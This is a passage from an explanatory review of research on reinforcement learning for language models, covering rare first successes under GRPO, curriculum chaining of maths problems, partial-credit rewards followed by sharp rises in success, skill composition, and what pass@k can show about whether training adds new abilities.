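| Name–task pairs (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | No difference detected | Pushed activations | Indirect |
| Features for grammar (Ge and colleagues; Bayazit and colleagues) | Varied by feature | Removed features | Yes, at the checkpoints tested |

Removing an internal structure damaged performance in three of these seven studies. The rotation circuit is the only one of those structures that researchers also showed had been growing long before performance improved. None of the seven studies prevented a precursor from forming, so none shows that the model had to acquire it before performance could improve. The earlier experiment on BERT's grammatical attention patterns came closer to showing this, because the researchers suppressed those patterns during training.

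A precursor can give a useful warning if it reliably appears first, even if it isn't necessary. But a probe can become less reliable as the model changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a probe to an OLMo model before reinforcement learning on code, and the probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71% during that training. With refitting along the way, accuracy fell only to 79%, so developers who rely on a probe would need to keep checking and refitting it.

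## Reinforcement learning when the first success is rare

After pretraining a model on text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers choose the problems and the rewards, so they can give one model an intermediate step and withhold it from another. That is hard to do with ordinary text, which mixes easy and hard material.

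A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125. The successful attempt counts for +0.875 and each failure for −0.125. If all eight fail, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

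### Eight steps in a row

Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently. It gets all eight right with probability 0.3⁸, or about once in 15,000 attempts. In groups of 16 attempts, about one group in 950 contains a success. If a checker rewarded the first step alone, 30% of attempts would earn the reward, and nearly every group would contain both successes and failures.

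As with exact-match scoring, early progress barely changes the final score. If the chance of getting each step right rises to 0.5, the model still gets all eight right only once in 256 attempts on average. But here the final score is also the training signal, so the model receives almost no reward for that progress.

Starting with shorter problems avoids the wait for a first success. Suppose the model practises the first step alone, and training adds another step each time the model gets every current step right 90% of the time. When training adds the eighth and final step, which the model gets right 30% of the time, the model already solves the whole problem with probability 0.9⁷ × 0.3, or about 14%.

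### How many successes a run needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how rare a success can be before learning fails. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on nine million text games. In one type of game, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures a hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the games showed a player switching tools in time, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for opening the chest.

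Before each run, they calculated how many groups should contain at least one winning switch:

expected successful groups = Σ_i [1 − (1 − q_i)^N]

The sum runs over all groups, N is the number of attempts per group, and q_i is the starting model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at that group's problem. About half of the runs learned to switch when the sum was 35, one in ten when it was 10, and nine in ten when it was 80. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method.

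The same total number of attempts can therefore give different results depending on how they are grouped. With groups of 4 or 16 attempts, nine runs in ten learned to switch. With groups of 256, which meant far fewer groups, only one run in ten did.

The outcome was also nearly all or nothing. Of 210 runs that tested nine such rules, 138 learned none, 53 learned all nine, and 19 fell in between. When the training games showed a timely switch in at most one of every 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made switching rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs in the one-in-232 case succeeded.

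### Chaining short problems into longer ones

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds long problems from GSM8K school maths questions by feeding each answer into the next question. In the paper's example, the first answer is a babysitter's earnings, and the second question uses ten times that amount as the price of a wallet. The model receives a reward only for the last answer.

They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, first on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Each stage had 200 questions or chains and 200 training steps. Three comparison models were trained with the same total computation. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

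| Training | 1 question | Chain of 2 | Chain of 3 | Chain of 4 | Chain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| One to five in order | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

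Each stage also made the next one easier to start. Training on chains of up to three raised the model's success rate on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before it had trained on any chains of that length. This is good evidence that the shorter chains were stepping stones, since the model could learn them separately and learning them helped where direct training failed.

Single questions did not serve the same purpose. The starting model got 82.8% of them right, so it would have solved 68.5% of two-question chains if errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require a further skill, keeping track of intermediate results. Unusual numbers carried over from earlier answers could also make the later questions harder.

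In the theoretical model, a training update is reliable only if the expected number of successful attempts is large enough. Success on a full chain becomes exponentially rarer as the chain gets longer, so training directly on full chains needs exponentially more attempts per update. If the model masters each length before moving to the next, the number of attempts per update grows only in proportion to the length. The total number of attempts then grows polynomially, as it would with a reward for every step. This result assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that each new length depends on a separate set of weights.

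Rare success may not fully explain the results, though. The starting model solved 3.6% of chains of five. If that rate applied to every problem, 44% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. Mixed training also included plenty of easy questions, yet it left the model worse than before on every chain. The order of training clearly mattered, but the comparison doesn't show why.

In the earlier experiment on function composition, training on a mixture of lengths was enough, but that model learned from correct answers instead of its own attempts. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that in reinforcement learning on mixed lengths, when the lengths differ greatly in difficulty, reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly.

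Training on chains also helped with some other tasks. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single questions. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on logic puzzles but fell slightly on geometry.

### Partial credit before a sharp rise

Programming problems allow another kind of intermediate reward, because a program can pass some tests and fail others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this reward in DELTA, a collection of artificial programming tasks. Some come from a game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen solutions written in it during pretraining.

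In one family of problems, the program must accept every tape that contains a given colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with three kinds of reward.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for passing every test | No progress |
| For the share of tests passed | Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
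| For the share of tests passed, then only for passing every test | Under 1% success for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sharp rise to nearly 100% |

They call the rise grokking, but unlike the networks that learned modular addition, this model had been failing its training problems too.

A simple model shows how such a rise can follow from steady learning. Suppose the model makes one choice and picks the right option with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is an adjustable weight. The average reward is p, so gradient training changes θ at a rate of p(1 − p). The probability then changes at a rate of

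dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Starting from 0.1%, p takes about 905 units of time to reach 1%, another 95 to reach 10%, and only 27 more to reach 90%. The same process operates throughout, but p spends almost nine tenths of the time below 1%. Real training involves many choices and usually rescales the rewards, so the times would differ. Still, Sun and colleagues used 768 attempts per step, so even a success rate of 0.5% would give about four successes per step.

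Easier problems could replace the partial credit, but only if they were of the right kind. After some basic tasks, one model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, while another practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. Other language models had found these two types of problem about equally hard. The first model later mastered the target problems, while the second stayed at a low success rate, so extra practice with the programming language alone was probably not enough.

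Partial credit does not always lead to full success either. On a harder family of problems, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed them all.

### Learning to combine known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that knows the parts of a task also needs practice in combining them. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as removing its vowels. The functions had meaningless names, so the model had to remember what each one did. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct final strings.

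Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but left accuracy on combinations of three near zero. Training that included combinations of two raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. The test used functions that the model had not practised combining.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string combinations raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%. A model that had not first learned basic Countdown failed completely, so it needed both basic Countdown skills and practice in combining skills.

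Other experiments differ on how much help a model needs. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that became good at separate maths skills mostly failed problems that combined two of them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model knew the individual parts, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved it only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Yuan and colleagues' model needed no such examples, perhaps because it practised on combinations of two, which it could sometimes solve from the start.

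The type of training matters too. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on its own successful attempts at combinations of two, and it never exceeded 2.6% on combinations of three. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) suggests this is because successful attempts can contain bad steps, which imitation copies along with the good ones. GRPO also uses the failures, so it discourages steps more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

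Abdulsalam and colleagues studied this with a transformer trained only on data they had designed. The model first learned rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to one symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the hardest problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to combine rules, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a". Its pretraining data contained no such combined steps.

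Reinforcement learning first strengthened the single steps. Combined steps began to increase after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. The training problems ranged from ones that single steps could solve to ones slightly too long for that, so the model could earn rewards before it had learned to combine steps.

The researchers also changed the pretraining data. When shortening steps rarely followed one another, the model never reliably learned to combine them. Adding more shortening steps without putting more of them in a row did not fix this. Besides knowing each rule, the model needed to have seen short sequences of steps.

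### What pass@k can rule out

The usual way to check whether a model could already do something before reinforcement learning is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, independently, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Researchers average this over many problems. For the eight-step problem, s is about 1 in 15,000.

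| Attempts (k) | Pass@k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% |
| 128 | 0.8% |
| 1,024 | 6.5% |
| 15,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

A model with this success rate would usually fail 1,024 times in a row, even though it sometimes gets the answer right. Failing every attempt only puts an upper limit on the success rate. With 95% confidence, 128 straight failures on one problem put the rate below about 2.3%, and 1,024 put it below about 0.3%.

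Failing in k attempts doesn't prove that a model can't succeed, however large k is. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so every answer of finite length is possible. With enough attempts, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution.

A high pass@k can also overstate ability, because a model may reach the right answer to a math problem through wrong reasoning. This problem is smaller for programs that must pass many tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest GSM8K questions that a base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one attempt had correct reasoning.

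### New abilities or higher success rates

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but did not teach them new ways of reasoning.

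Which model leads can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

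*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern by comparing individual questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at some of them. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model did solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem.

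Yuan and colleagues reply that such benchmarks contain many problems the base model can already solve, so a model has little need to learn anything new. In their experiment, as the number of attempts per problem increased, the gap between the trained and starting models shrank on easy problems and widened on hard ones. For combinations of five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. But a gap can also widen at first if the starting model's success rate is very low but not zero, so this doesn't prove that the starting model was unable to produce the solutions.

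Abdulsalam and colleagues have stronger evidence because they knew everything in the pretraining data. On their two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the problems too long for single steps, even in 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, out of 40 at each level. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a combined step that its training had never required.

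Another approach is to have a teacher guide the model before reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) did this with problems at or beyond the limit of what the model could solve, and results improved with both 1 and 256 attempts. Some of the new reasoning may have come from the teacher, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can discover by itself.

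The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. If a capability has to be reliable, a model that goes from one success in 15,000 attempts to nine in ten has gained a new capability, even though it could already produce the solution. On ordinary benchmarks, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing successes more frequent, and it sometimes loses rare ones. The controlled experiments show that it can also combine known parts into solutions that the starting model practically never produced.

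### What happens when a step is missing

These experiments are among the few in which researchers deliberately supplied or withheld a step while training a language model, so they give better evidence about stepping stones than the order in which skills appear at successive checkpoints. They also show that a useful step can be quite specific. Practice with colour patterns helped when practice with binary numbers did not, and combinations of two functions helped when single functions did not.

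However, the researchers already knew how to divide these tasks into parts. Most of the models had also learned a lot from ordinary text beforehand, so the results don't show whether pretraining supplies similar steps for the abilities it produces.

A model that fails without an intermediate step might also succeed with more training. In DELTA, the starting model failed all 128 attempts at each test problem. If there were 100 such problems, its average success rate could have been as high as 0.023%, or about one success every six training steps. Sun and colleagues saw no progress from direct training, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models learned a seemingly unreachable skill when given four to eight times as much training. Much longer runs without the intermediate step would show whether it made the skill possible or only reduced the training needed, though it would be a stepping stone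 either way.
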